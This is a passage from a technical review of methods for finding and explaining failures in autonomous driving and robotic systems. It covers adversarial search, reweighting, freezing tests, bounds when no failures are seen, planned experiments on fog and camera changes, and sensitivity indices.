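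Even methods designed for the third task can miss a kind of failure. In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, one test system is an upright pendulum that can fail in two ways. A standard sampling method, which repeatedly shifts its draws towards the worst runs so far, ended up pushing the pendulum in only one direction and so produced only one of the two failures. System D also has two kinds of failure, and an adversary that finds the foggy kind first may never return the other. (Some adversaries earn extra reward for failures unlike those already found.)

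The reward can also lead an adversary to spend its time searching for failures that never occur. Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, repeated an earlier test of a driving program called TransFuser in the CARLA simulator. The adversary could make small changes to a vehicle ahead, a pedestrian, the fog, the rain and the height of the sun. It tried to make the car break six requirements, such as staying in lane and not hitting the pedestrian. It succeeded with the easiest requirements first, then spent much of its remaining time trying to make the car hit fixed objects such as traffic lights, because just getting close to them earned a high reward. In 60 repetitions of four hours each, the car never hit one.

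The same experiment shows why counting an adversary's moves is no better than counting settings. Only four of the 17 available moves changed the speed or steering of the vehicle ahead, so if a test picks moves at random, about three-quarters of the moves in any run, failing or not, affect something else. Yet Giamattei and colleagues plotted the collisions with that vehicle and found that the car hit it whenever the vehicle stopped partly in the car's lane. To learn whether the weather contributed, a tester would have to repeat the search with the weather fixed.

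### From failures to failure rates

A list of failures can reveal a parameter's influence if the failures occur in the right proportions. Bayes' rule gives the chance of failure at a particular setting *x*:

P(fail | *x*) = P(fail) × *p*(*x* | fail) / *p*(*x*).

Here *p*(*x*) is how common the setting is in the input distribution, and *p*(*x* | fail) is how common it is among the failures. System D fails in 9.75 per cent of runs. Fog exceeds 0.95 in 5 per cent of runs and in 51.3 per cent of failures, so the chance that D fails in such fog is 0.0975 × 0.513 / 0.05 = 1. This is correct because D always fails when fog exceeds 0.95.

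The formula holds only if the failures follow the input distribution, restricted to runs that fail. A tester who draws runs at random from that distribution and keeps every failure meets the condition. An adversary generally does not. Suppose that 90 per cent of the failures it returns for system D have fog above 0.95. The formula then gives

0.0975 × 0.9 / 0.05 = 1.755,

which cannot be a probability. For thinner fog, it gives 0.0975 × 0.1 / 0.95 = 0.01, a fifth of the true rate of 0.05.

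The formula can also give wrong answers that are harder to notice than an impossible one. If 40 per cent of the returned failures had dense fog, it would give 0.78, which is wrong but looks reasonable.

Ehre, Papaioannou and Straub (2023), in *Variance-based reliability sensitivity with dependent inputs using failure samples*, use the same rule to calculate first-order indices:

*S*ᵢ = P(fail) / [1 − P(fail)] × Var[*p*(*x*ᵢ | fail) / *p*(*x*ᵢ)].

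With the correct proportions, system D's fog index is 0.49, which is its true value. The index is 1.64 with the list that has 90 per cent dense fog, and 0.28 with the list that has 40 per cent.

When the condition holds, the method needs far fewer simulation runs. On a test function with three inputs and a failure rate of about 5 in 1000, Ehre and colleagues estimated first-order indices from 40,000 runs. Two methods based on pick-freeze used 2.5 million and 7.5 million runs and gave less precise estimates.

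Total indices are harder to estimate, because the total index of one input requires the joint distribution of all the others among the failures. Ehre and colleagues found significant inaccuracies with only four inputs. In a model of a wind turbine's foundation, 82 numbers describe the strength of the soil, and they call the equivalent calculation for that group technically impossible. A pedestrian described by 600 numbers is well beyond this method. Fog is a single number, so we can still estimate its first-order index and the curve of P(fail | *f*), which would distinguish all four example systems. The difficulty is in getting failures in the right proportions.

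### Correcting for the search

If the tester knows how the adversary chose its runs, reweighting them can correct the proportions afterwards, as in importance sampling. Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, give the formula for a learned adversary that draws each run *x* with probability *q*(*x*), when the same run would occur in operation with probability *p*(*x*):

P(fail) ≈ (1/*n*) Σ *Z*(*x*ᵢ) *p*(*x*ᵢ) / *q*(*x*ᵢ),

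where *Z* is 1 for a failure, as before.

Suppose that in system D the adversary draws fog above 0.95 in 31 per cent of its runs instead of 5 per cent, and leaves the distribution of the delay unchanged. In 1000 runs, it should find 310 failures in dense fog and about 34.5 in thinner fog, so 90 per cent of its failures occur in dense fog. Each failure in dense fog gets a weight of 0.05 / 0.31 = 0.161, and each of the others gets 0.95 / 0.69 = 1.377. The weighted counts are 50 and 47.5, which give the correct failure rate of 9.75 per cent and return dense fog's share of the failures to 51 per cent.

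Weighting cannot recover runs that the adversary never makes. If the adversary always sets the fog above 0.95, *q* is zero everywhere else, and the list will not include the late steps that cause failures in clear air. The pendulum had nearly the same problem.

In other cases, nobody knows *q*. A program that moves deterministically from one run to the next has no probability of choosing a run, and a tester who saved only the ten worst collisions has lost the information needed to calculate one. A learning adversary changes *q* as it goes, but the tester can account for this if the program records each run's probability when it draws the run. Often the tester doesn't know *p* either. Weather records can supply it for fog, but not for a pedestrian making a particular series of moves.

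Long sequences make the estimate less reliable even when both distributions are known. In the example of the pedestrian with 100 independent steps, suppose an adversary raises the chance of a step towards the road only slightly, from 50 to 60 per cent. A run with 50 such steps then gets 58 times the weight of a run with 60. A few unusual runs can dominate the estimate, and the tester may have only one or two of them.

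### Freezing one side at a time

A freezing test avoids these difficulties. The tester holds either fog or behaviour fixed and checks whether the adversary can still cause a failure, instead of working out how the failures in the adversary's list divide between the two.

The paired version uses two searches. In the first, the tester holds the fog at zero and lets the adversary search over the pedestrian's delay. In the second, the tester holds the delay at zero, so that the pedestrian steps out at once, and lets the adversary search over the fog. In a third run, without a search, the tester fixes the fog at its worst value, draws the delay from its ordinary distribution, and records the failure rate.

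| System | Failures with fog at 0, searching over delay? | Failures with delay at 0, searching over fog? | Failure rate with fog at 1, ordinary delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | Yes | 100% |
| B | No | No | 50% |
| C | Yes | No | 10% |
| D | Yes | Yes | 100% |

A tester needs both freezes to learn whether fog is sufficient for failure or only necessary. Clearing the fog removes every failure in both A and B, so fog was necessary in both. When the fog is dense and the pedestrian steps out at once, A still fails but B does not, so fog was sufficient only in A. B's failures also depend on the pedestrian stepping out late, so an engineer could also prevent them by making the car cope with late steps.

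That result depends on where the tester fixes the delay. If the tester fixes it at 0.6 instead of zero, the search over fog finds failures in B as well, and B gives the same two results as A. The third run guards against this mistake, since with ordinary pedestrians A fails every time and B only half the time. It also shows how much the failures in fog depend on the delay. A version of B that failed only for delays above 0.99 would give the same two results as B itself, but its failure rate in the third run would be 1 per cent. The first run is still needed because A and D both fail every time in the densest fog, so the third run cannot distinguish them.

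The worst value of fog can be below the maximum. A car that parks itself in very dense fog may be in more danger in moderate fog, because it keeps driving. The tester should therefore look for the worst value before the third run, and the search over fog is a good place to start.

Freezing behaviour is harder when the adversary controls a pedestrian step by step. The tester can replace those steps with one or more ordinary walks from the pedestrian model that supplies the input distribution. This is better than setting everything to zero, which would leave a pedestrian who never moves. The tester also has to decide separately how to set the starting position. In Koren and colleagues' second set-up, a pedestrian who more or less kept walking still collided with the car, so freezing the steps would probably produce a very similar collision. The tester would then know to examine the starting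 position.

Replaying the old failures in clear air takes less effort than searching again, but it can't replace a new search because it shows only whether those particular failures needed fog. In system D, a collision with fog at 0.97 and a delay of 0.3 disappears when the fog clears. So would most of the failures on a list where 90 per cent were foggy. But a new search in clear air would soon find that a delay above 0.95 also causes a collision.

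### Making the comparison fair

A frozen search that finds no failures is informative only if it was good enough to find any that existed. The original and frozen searches therefore need equal budgets. If one random run in 2000 fails, 10,000 runs will almost certainly include a failure, while 1000 runs will miss it about 61 per cent of the time. A tester who gave the original search 10,000 runs and the frozen one 1000 could easily conclude, wrongly, that the fog explained the difference.

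A learning adversary also has to train again after each freeze. If it trained in dense fog, it may have learned moves that rely on the car seeing late, and those could be useless in clear air even if other moves would work. Retraining takes time. Giamattei and colleagues' adversaries explored mostly at random for the first 48 minutes of each four-hour repetition, and for roughly that long they found no more than random testing did. A frozen search that stopped then would be weak evidence of what a trained adversary could do.

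The same paper shows why every comparison needs to include a random search. The study it replicated had reported that an adversary outperformed random testing, but the code detected collisions differently in the two cases. It used the simulator's collision sensors for the adversary and the distance between objects for random testing, and that distance often stayed slightly above zero when objects collided. When both used the sensors, the adversary's advantage disappeared.

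| Route | Adversary | Random, with sensors | Random, distance only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.15 | 6.20 | 1.70 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 15.35 | 5.50 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 5.30 | 1.10 |

The figures give the average number of violations per four-hour repetition. An error this large between the frozen and unfrozen searches would look like a large effect of fog.

Giamattei and colleagues next tried a better learning method for finding collisions with the vehicle ahead. It found about twice as many as random testing on the straight and right-turn routes, but fewer than random testing on the left-turn route. The adversary earned a reward for bringing the two vehicles close together, and on the left-turn route it learned to do so without a collision. If a tester had frozen the fog and seen this drop without a random baseline, they might have concluded that freezing the fog had made the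 car safer.

Testers also need to repeat each test with several random seeds. On the straight route, the original adversary made the car break a traffic rule in one of 20 repetitions, so a tester who ran only one repetition would have had a 95 per cent chance of seeing no violation. Repetitions take a long time, though. Running 20 for each of three methods on three routes took 720 hours.

Some runs also give different results when nothing has changed. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, distinguishes tests whose outcome is random from tests that depend on something left over from an earlier run, and recommends restoring the same starting state to fix the second problem. For a freezing test, the tester can repeat a few failed runs with the fog unchanged. If some of them pass, clearing the fog will seem to prevent failures that would have disappeared anyway.

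### When a search finds nothing

Suppose the frozen search finds no failure, and the tester adds *n* independent random runs with the fog at zero, which also all pass. If the true failure rate in clear air is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest rate that would still produce a clean record at least 5 per cent of the time satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3/*n*.

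If n runs produce no failures, the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval for the failure rate is about 3/n. After 300 runs in clear air without a failure, the failure rate there is probably below 1 per cent. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 takes 30,000 such runs. For 99 per cent confidence, the 3 becomes about 4.6.

Medical researchers use this "rule of three" for side effects that no patient in a trial has experienced. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30, but warns that seeing no events does not show that a treatment cannot cause them. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also applies to subgroups, such as patients of a certain age. In that case, *n* is the number of people in the subgroup, not in the whole trial. Likewise, if dense fog occurs in 2 per cent of 300 clean runs, the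 tester has seen it only six times. A car that fails in 39 per cent of dense-fog encounters would still have a 5 per cent chance of passing all six.

The rule needs independent runs from the input distribution, so it doesn't apply to an adaptive search, which chooses each run based on earlier ones. In system D, the search might spend all 300 runs making small changes around moderate fog and a moderate delay, and never cross either threshold. With *n* = 300, the rule would then give an upper bound of 1 per cent on the failure rate, although the system fails in 9.75 per cent of ordinary runs. But a good adversary could provide stronger evidence than 300 random runs, because it concentrates on the most dangerous conditions, so the number of runs alone doesn't show how strong the evidence is.

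Software testers have studied the problem more closely. They use *fuzzing*, which feeds a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs, and need to know when it is safe to stop. Böhme describes a company whose fuzzer helps certify the security of medical devices under a scheme that does not specify how much fuzzing is enough. For random inputs, he suggests counting the kinds of program behaviour that have appeared exactly once. If there are *f*₁ of them after *n* inputs, the next input will produce a new kind with probability about *f*₁/*n*. If no error has appeared so far, this is also an upper bound on the probability that the next input reveals one.

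Many modern fuzzers are adaptive, meaning that they keep inputs that reached new parts of the program and modify them. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found that estimators designed for non-adaptive fuzzing substantially underestimate the remaining risk for these fuzzers. The chance of finding a particular error rises as the search improves, so the past record understates the chance that the next input will reveal an error. They warn that an engineer might need to run the fuzzer for orders of magnitude longer before the risk falls to the estimated level. They also derive estimators that allow for this bias, but these still estimate the chance that the fuzzer's next input reveals an error, not a car's failure rate on the road.

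Some adaptive searches come with probabilistic guarantees. *Part-X* (2021) divides the input space into regions, fits a statistical model to the results in each, and estimates how much of the space leads to failure. Its guarantees depend on those models and on further assumptions, so a tester would have to check that both hold for the system being tested. Independent random runs need far fewer assumptions but are poor at finding rare failures. It therefore makes sense to use the adversary to look for failures and random runs to bound how common they are.

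### Confirming the explanation on fresh runs

A tester who tries many explanations will usually find one that fits. Among 20 weather and traffic settings that have no influence on failures, one will probably look important by chance in a small set of failures. The tester can guard against this by choosing the explanation using one set of runs and testing it on another.

In *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents* (2026), Xu, Sun and colleagues applied this remedy to language-model agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks for a user. They first picked the procedure that made an agent most successful on average, then searched for types of task on which that procedure's advantage shrank. A *stress rule* gives more weight to certain tasks according to features known in advance, such as the length of the goal or the tools required.

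One study split 80 tasks from the benchmark τ-bench into a discovery set and a confirmation set of 40 each. Each model ran every task under three procedures with two random seeds, which makes 480 episodes per model. For Qwen3-8B, the best procedure on the discovery tasks added planning and a checking step to the basic loop of reasoning and tool use. It succeeded 3.75 percentage points more often than the basic loop on those tasks, but the two succeeded equally often on the confirmation tasks.

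The search did not find stable stress rules either. Xu and colleagues repeatedly resampled the discovery tasks and searched again to see whether the same rule came back. They had decided in advance to make no claim from any rule with a stability below 0.60. The highest stability was 0.37 for Qwen3-8B and 0.27 for a second model, Qwen2.5-7B. The search also picked a different procedure and different rules for the second model. The study confirmed none of the ten claims planned for each model. Without the second set of tasks, a team could have adopted the checking step and reported a weakness in one type of task, even though the weakness would not have appeared in another sample.

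The study is small. Each procedure had 80 episodes in the discovery set, so the 3.75-point advantage is three extra successes. On the confirmation tasks, the standard error of the difference was 7.9 points, too large to rule out a benefit from the checking step. In the paper's simulations, a study of this size had a 4 to 11 per cent chance of detecting a ten-point effect under a stress rule, depending on the statistical test. Neither model succeeded on more than about a fifth of the tasks, and the second model was tested on the same 80 tasks as the first.

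Their simulations are better evidence that separating the data helps, although the gain is modest. With samples of 1000, 95 per cent intervals contained the true value in 91.6 per cent of trials when they used the same data to choose the rule and calculate the interval, and in 93.6 per cent when they used separate data. They also built a weakness into a simulated study with 200 confirmation tasks, and the procedure found and confirmed it in 64.6 per cent of trials.

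Before the fresh runs in a driving test, the tester would write down the claim, for example that the car fails in fog above 0.8 and almost never below it. Xu and colleagues kept all runs of a task on the same side of the split, because more seeds on the same tasks cannot replace new tasks. Similarly, if every failure in the first set came from one crossing, the confirmation runs need other crossings as well as new seeds.

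## Experiments that vary the environment on a fixed plan

The failures an adversary finds are hard to interpret because the choice of runs depended on the search. In a planned experiment, the experimenters choose the conditions before the first run and test all of them, including those that look harmless. They can then calculate the failure rate at each setting directly, without correcting for a search. Such experiments have varied fog, rain, light, camera position and the arrangement of objects. One or two settings often had much larger effects than the rest, but which ones depended on how the experimenters defined failure and how widely they varied each setting.

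### Fog and the car that barely moved

An early example is the cruise-control test that Majumdar and colleagues ran in Paracosm in 2019. A neural network used camera images to drive a simulated car behind another car. It had learned from 1034 examples of a person driving behind a red car on a two-lane road in clear air. The test varied the starting gap (8 to 40 metres), the lead car's top speed (3 to 8 metres per second) and colour (black, red, yellow or blue), the fog density (0 to 1) and the number of lanes (two or four). Each of the 100 runs counted as a failure if the network's car collided or moved less than five metres in 15 seconds.

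Majumdar and colleagues concluded that fog appeared to affect failures the most, though in their counts it mostly changed the kind of failure.

| | Fog below 0.5 | Fog of 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 51 | 49 |
| Collisions | 12 | 0 |
| Car barely moved | 1 | 15 |
| Failures of either kind | 13 (25%) | 15 (31%) |

In dense fog the network hardly accelerated the car, so it hit nothing. Dense fog therefore made the car safer if only collisions count as failures, but fog made little difference if standing still counts too. Splitting the runs at a fog density of 0.5 explains about 13 per cent of the variance in collisions and 15 per cent of the variance in whether the car barely moved, but less than 1 per cent of the variance in whether either failure occurred. The colour of the car in front explains about 6 per cent of the variance in this combined measure, although with 100 runs this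 could easily be chance.

(The published counts don't quite agree. The fog columns contain 12 collisions, and the columns for every other parameter contain 14. If both missing collisions happened in dense fog, fog's share of the variance in collisions would fall to 8 per cent, but the pattern would be the same.)

Majumdar and colleagues reasonably counted a stationary car as a failure, since otherwise a car could pass every test by never moving. But slowing down in dense fog is often sensible, and the five-metre rule doesn't distinguish caution from an inability to drive. Their table lists the two kinds of failure separately, which avoids having to decide between them.

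Another experiment in the same paper shows how an average can hide a large effect. A network had to label the road pixels in images that covered all eight combinations of two or four lanes, no other cars or five, and noon or evening light, with 10 to 16 images for each combination. Evening light reduced the share of road pixels that the network found by 19 percentage points on average. False alarms, where the network labelled something else as road, rose by 13 to 17 points in evening light on two-lane roads but fell by 13 to 14 points on four-lane roads, so the average change was only about one point. The evening light also came from the opposite direction, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of brightness from that of direction.

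### A stop sign behind an ambulance

*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, in which a simulated car drove towards a stop sign at a constant 30 miles per hour. Five object detectors processed the camera images, and each output its confidence that a stop sign was present. The detectors passed if their average confidence reached 0.75 while the car was at least 25.55 metres from the sign, its stopping distance on a dry road, and stayed above 0.75 afterwards.

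The first set of runs used three levels each of cloud, rain and fog (0, 33 and 67 per cent), three heights of the sun and three directions of the sun. It combined these with four scenes, one with a clear view of the sign and three in which an object obscured it slightly, moderately or heavily. Testing every combination took 3⁵ × 4 = 972 runs. A second set of 1056 runs extended the weather to the simulator's limits and added more objects, including trees, bushes and graffiti.

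Among the weather settings, fog and a low sun had the largest effects. More fog reduced the detectors' confidence in all four scenes, and the results were least stable in dense fog at night. But several runs suggest that an obstructed view can matter more than the weather. In four of them, the same parked ambulance partly hid the sign.

| Weather and light | Distance from the sign at which confidence passed 0.75 |
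|---|---|
| Clear, daytime | about 13.5 m |
| Heavy rain, night | about 12.5 m |
| Heavy rain and some cloud, daytime | 11 to 12 m |
| Heavy cloud, some rain and fog, night | 11 to 12 m |

With a clear view in good weather, the detectors passed well before 25.55 metres. The ambulance alone was therefore enough to make them fail on a clear day, and bad weather delayed detection by only another metre or two. In the second set, the detectors also failed in clear weather when the sign's colour, contrast and texture were altered. Their confidence at the stopping distance was about 0.40, compared with 0.70 in a run with full cloud, the heaviest rain, thick fog, a low sun and a tree in the way. Vassilev and colleagues chose these runs as illustrations, so the runs show that the detectors could fail without bad weather, but not how often each cause would make them fail.

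The experiment measured the detectors' confidence, so its results do not show how often a car would have failed to stop. It also used the dry-road stopping distance throughout. By the paper's formula, a car at this speed with a one-second reaction time needs about 51 metres to stop on wet asphalt, so it would have to recognise the sign from twice as far away. Rain could therefore be much more dangerous than its effect on the detectors suggests.

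### The same fog in different driving situations

A *vision-language-action model* is a neural network that takes in images and text and produces movements. Some of those built for driving also write a short explanation of each decision. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested one of these, Alpamayo R1, on 1996 clips of real driving. They made eight altered versions of each clip: four with different strengths of random image noise, one darker, one brighter, one with light fog (visibility of about 500 metres) and one with heavy fog (about 100 metres). That gives 15,968 altered clips, each with its original for comparison.

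The model predicts the car's path over the next 6.4 seconds, and the main outcome was the average distance between the predicted and actual paths. This error was 2.00 metres in unaltered clips. Light fog added 0.06 metres, heavy fog 0.09 and the strongest noise 0.30. Despite the paper's title, heavy fog increased the average error by less than 5 per cent.

The average hides some larger changes. In 47 per cent of clips, heavy fog moved the predicted path by more than 5 metres from the prediction for the unaltered clip. This distance combines the displacements at all 64 points on the path. If Priyadershi and Frtunikj used the standard formula for such a distance, a total of 5 metres corresponds to a typical displacement of about 0.6 metres per point, much less than the width of a lane. They nevertheless describe a shift of more than 5 metres on their measure as enough to leave several lanes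 at highway speeds.

These figures are not collision rates. The clips were recordings, so the model's decisions could not change what happened next. In actual driving, a small error might have grown over several seconds, or the model might have corrected it in the next frame. The measure can also count caution as failure, as in the cruise-control test. If the model slows down in fog where the recorded driver did not, the error increases even though the decision may be right.

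*When and How Severely* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) examines how these effects vary with the driving situation. It uses the same 1,996 clips and the same model, so it is a further analysis of the first experiment, not an independent confirmation. It reports that fog does the most harm at stop signals and when passing other vehicles. *Lost in Fog* also lists stop signals among the worst affected situations, along with following another vehicle, but describes passing as fairly resilient. Both papers therefore support the claim that fog's effect depends on the situation, though they differ on which situations it affects most.

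The later paper also sets a noise limit for each situation, defined as the strongest noise at which the average error stays within 15 per cent of its ordinary value. The limit for stop signals is the strongest noise tested, while the limit for following a vehicle is lower. Yet the error increased by similar amounts, up to 0.36 metres at stop signals and 0.34 metres when following. The limits differ because the model was less accurate at stop signals to begin with. Its ordinary error there is 2.47 metres, which allows an increase of 0.37 metres, while its ordinary error when following a vehicle is 1.75 metres, which allows only 0.26. If the allowed increase were a fixed number of metres, stop signals would look slightly worse. The ranking is also uncertain, since only 56 per cent of the paper's resampled datasets put the limit for stop signals at the strongest noise.

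Priyadershi and Frtunikj themselves warn against relying on the limit alone. When noise, fog or a change of brightness altered the model's explanation, 11.8 per cent of cases at stop signals had very large path changes, compared with 2.9 per cent of cases in which the car was keeping to its lane. A wrong decision about whether to stop changes the path much more than a small steering error does.

### Camera position and starting pose in robot arms

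In robotics, as in driving, a few settings seem to cause most failures. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten vision-language-action models that control a simulated robot arm in tasks such as "pick up the alphabet soup". On the original tasks, the models succeeded in 77 to 98 per cent of attempts. The experimenters then changed one of seven things at a time: the camera's viewpoint, the arm's starting pose, the light, the background textures, the layout of objects, the wording of the instruction or the amount of image noise.

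| Change | Average fall in success | Smallest fall | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 62 points | 19 | 91 |
| Starting pose of the arm | 60 points | 45 | 88 |
| Light | 30 points | 6 | 72 |
| Background textures | 23 points | 3 | 65 |

On average, changes to the viewpoint and starting pose lowered performance about twice as much as changes to the light. The drops varied widely between models, partly because the models used different cameras. OpenVLA, which had a single camera overlooking the scene, lost 72 points when the light changed. A later version called OpenVLA-OFT, which also had a camera on the robot's wrist, lost 11. A version of OpenVLA-OFT without the wrist camera lost 27. The wrist camera also helped when the viewpoint changed, as OpenVLA-OFT lost 37 points with it and 79 without it.

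Changing the wording of the instruction reduced success by 25 points on average, but by only 16 for OpenVLA-OFT, because that model made little use of the instruction. When Fei and colleagues gave it no instruction at all, it succeeded about as often as before on one group of tasks. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, success dropped almost to zero, and the model often still went for the original object. A small effect may therefore mean that a system handles a factor well, or that it doesn't use the factor even when it should.

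Fei and colleagues also tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2000 trials for each. Their measure of interaction is negative when

*s*(both) × *s*(neither) < *s*(first only) × *s*(second only),

where *s* is the success rate. In the main experiment, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 97 per cent of unchanged trials, 86 per cent with altered light and 60 per cent with an altered viewpoint. If the two changes acted independently, success with both would be 0.86 × 0.60 / 0.97, or about 53 per cent. Fei and colleagues report that pairs consistently did worse than independence would predict. Testing one change at a time therefore overstated how well the model would cope when several things changed together.

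### Every combination of six settings

The interactions are easier to see when an experiment tests every combination of settings. In *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026) tested a program that performs a J-turn, in which a reversing car spins through 180 degrees and drives away forwards. The program had reportedly succeeded 90 per cent of the time under the conditions in which it was developed. They ran all 1152 combinations of six settings once each in CARLA, and accepted a run if the car turned between 170 and 190 degrees and had stopped spinning and sliding by the end.

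They accepted only 16.9 per cent of the runs. One shouldn't expect this success rate on the road, because two of the six settings belong to the program itself: the reverse speed at which it starts to steer and the angle at which it starts to straighten the car. Half of the twelve combinations of these two settings never worked, and the grid gives them as much weight as the rest.

Since the grid contains every combination once, the published acceptance rates are enough to calculate how much of the variance each setting explains by itself.

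| Setting | Levels | Runs accepted at each level | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse speed at which steering starts | 6, 10, 14, 18 m/s | 15%, 48%, 4%, 1% | 25% |
| Wait before the manoeuvre | 0.5, 2.5, 4.5, 6.5 s | none at 0.5 s, 17% to 27% at the others | 8% |
| Weather | clear, cloudy, fog, rain | 20%, 20%, 5%, 23% | 4% |
| Time of day | day, night | 17%, 17% | 0% |
| Time the run continues afterwards | 0, 5, 10 s | 17% at each | 0% |

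The angle setting is missing from the table because its effect depends on the speed. At 10 metres per second, straightening later made success more likely. At 6 metres per second, the program succeeded in 44 per cent of runs with the angle that made it straighten earliest, and in none with the other two. Speed and angle together explain 34 per cent of the variance. Adding the wait and the weather brings this to 46 per cent, and the rest comes from interactions and any randomness between runs.

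Time of day and the extra time after the manoeuvre are *control parameters*, which Chandra Shekar and colleagues included because they should make no difference. The program follows a fixed schedule and doesn't need visual input, so darkness shouldn't affect it, and the extra time begins after the assessed part of the run. Acceptance rates varied by no more than half a percentage point across the levels of either parameter. A substantial difference would have indicated a problem with the set-up.

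Flat control parameters don't rule out every such problem. Fog appears to be the worst weather by far, but the car was already rolling at about half a metre per second at the start of the fog runs, and Chandra Shekar and colleagues say they cannot separate the two effects. The control parameters did not reveal this problem because the rolling start affected day and night runs in fog equally. Slippery roads probably don't explain the fog result, because the simulated road had only slightly less grip in fog than in clear weather, and the program did well in rain, where grip was much lower. The failures after a wait of half a second may be another quirk of the simulation, since the car was probably still settling on its suspension after the simulator placed it on the road.

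The results here also depended on the definition of success. The simulator's built-in score measured the car's heading over the whole run, including the time after the manoeuvre, and allowed an error of up to 25 degrees. By that score, the best combination was 18 metres per second with the latest angle, which succeeded in 54 per cent of runs. Under the stricter test, none of those runs succeeded, because the car typically turned only 158 degrees during the manoeuvre and drifted the rest of the way afterwards.

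### Changing the appearance but not the danger

A change that makes a scene dangerous also makes it look different, and an unfamiliar appearance can be enough to confuse a neural network. A failure after such a change may therefore have little to do with the danger. *EnvTrap* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) controls for this with 143 scene templates for robots, each in three versions. In the safe version, the robot can carry out its instruction without harm. In the trap version, the same objects are rearranged so that the same action causes an accident. For example, the object that the robot has to move now supports a heavy one, which will fall. In the *null-trap* version, the heavy object stands beside the one the robot has to move, so the scene has changed by about as much but the action is harmless.

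Comparing the trap with the null-trap isolates the effect of the dangerous relation between the objects. Liu and colleagues check each set of scenes before using it. The trap must stay stable for 30 seconds if the robot does nothing, the chosen action must cause the accident in the trap, and the same action must be harmless in the other two versions. A robot that repeats its usual action will therefore fail in the trap and succeed in the null-trap. If it fails in both, the unfamiliar arrangement probably caused the failures.

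The driving experiments could use the same idea. In the stop-sign test, the experimenters could park the ambulance beside the sign without hiding it. If the detectors still failed, the cause would be the ambulance's presence, not the blocked view. To separate rain's effect on the camera from its effect on the tyres, they could compare a wet-looking road that has normal grip with a slippery one that looks dry. A further problem is how realistic the simulated rain looks.

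### Comparing factors with different ranges

Because the experimenters set the environmental conditions, a difference between two levels shows the effect of the change, as long as nothing else changed with it. The fog runs did not meet this requirement because of the rolling start. The results also apply only to the levels tested. The J-turn program worked best at 10 metres per second and poorly at 6 and 14, but these results don't show how well it works at 8 or 12. In the driving model's noise test, four situations passed at the strongest noise, so their limits may be higher.

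Like an adversary's search, a planned experiment can't show the effect of something it never varied. In the cruise-control test, the speed of the car in front and the starting gap had little effect on failures, but that car just drove along in its lane. The stop-sign test had no other moving traffic, and the driving model ran on recordings that could not react to it. So we can't tell from these experiments whether fog causes more failures than dangerous moves by other road users.

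Even the factors that an experiment does vary may not be comparable. Fei and colleagues moved the camera up to twice as far from the scene, shifted it around the scene by 15 to 75 degrees and turned it by 2 to 10 degrees. For light, they changed the colour, the direction and the strength of reflections, and switched shadows on or off. No common scale relates a 75-degree camera shift to a missing shadow. These camera changes did more damage than these lighting changes, but a smaller camera shift or a much darker room might have reversed the order. The comparison of fog and noise in the driving model also depends on the settings tested, and its heavy fog still left 100 metres of visibility.

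The ranking can also change with training. Fei and colleagues further trained one version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs in varied scenes. Its success rate with altered viewpoints rose from 56 to 93 per cent, so viewpoint was no longer a major cause of failure. Its success rate with altered starting poses rose only from 22 to 30 per cent.

As with fog on the road, the ranking of settings in a workplace depends on how much each one varies there. A fixed camera might shift by only a degree or two in a year, while the arm might start from a different pose on every task. Starting pose would then matter far more than viewpoint, although the two did almost equal damage in the experiment.

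## Sensitivity studies of traffic scenarios

Testers can also set speeds, gaps and starting times as numbers before a run. Several studies have varied these inputs and left weather out, and in most of these studies two or three inputs still accounted for most of the variation in the outcome.

### Two speeds in a lane change

*Scenario-based Parameter Boundary Reduction Approach for Highly Automated Driving Vehicles* (Khatun, Litagin and colleagues, 2023) simulates a car that moves into the left lane of a straight motorway while another car approaches from behind in that lane. It scores each run by *time to collision*, the distance between two road users divided by the speed at which that distance is shrinking.

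They estimated the indices twice, first with inputs taken from drone recordings of a German motorway and then with inputs drawn evenly from assumed ranges. The recordings did not give the duration of the lane change, so the first analysis had three inputs and 50,000 runs, while the second had four and 60,000.

| Input | Assumed range | Recorded: first-order | Recorded: total | Assumed: first-order | Assumed: total |
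|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of the car behind | 120–160 km/h | 0.24 | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| Speed of the car changing lanes | 100–160 km/h | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.15 | 0.86 |
| Gap between them | 0–80 m | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Duration of the lane change | 1–3 s | not available | not available | 0.04 | 0.00 |

The two speeds matter mostly in combination. Their interaction accounts for roughly 60 per cent of the variance in the first analysis and 75 per cent in the second. This makes sense because a car approaching at 140 km/h is a danger to one travelling at 100 but not to one travelling at 150.

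The ranking also changes with the input distribution. The speed of the car behind ranks first with the recorded values, while the speed of the car changing lanes ranks first with the assumed ones. Khatun and colleagues tried four estimation formulas, and with the largest samples all four gave the same ranking in each case. But the formulas used the same runs, and the margins are small. With 24,000 runs instead of 60,000, the formula used for the table reversed the order of the total indices in the second analysis.

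The first analysis is also less realistic than it sounds, because the method assumes independent inputs and so combines speeds and gaps from different recordings. If drivers leave larger gaps when they approach faster, the analysis misses that relation.

The result for the gap is hard to believe. If the simulator had applied the definition of time to collision to an evenly distributed starting gap, the gap's total index would be at least 0.25, whatever the speeds. A first-order index of 0.04 with a total index of 0.00 is also impossible for independent inputs, so at least one of the two estimates is wrong.

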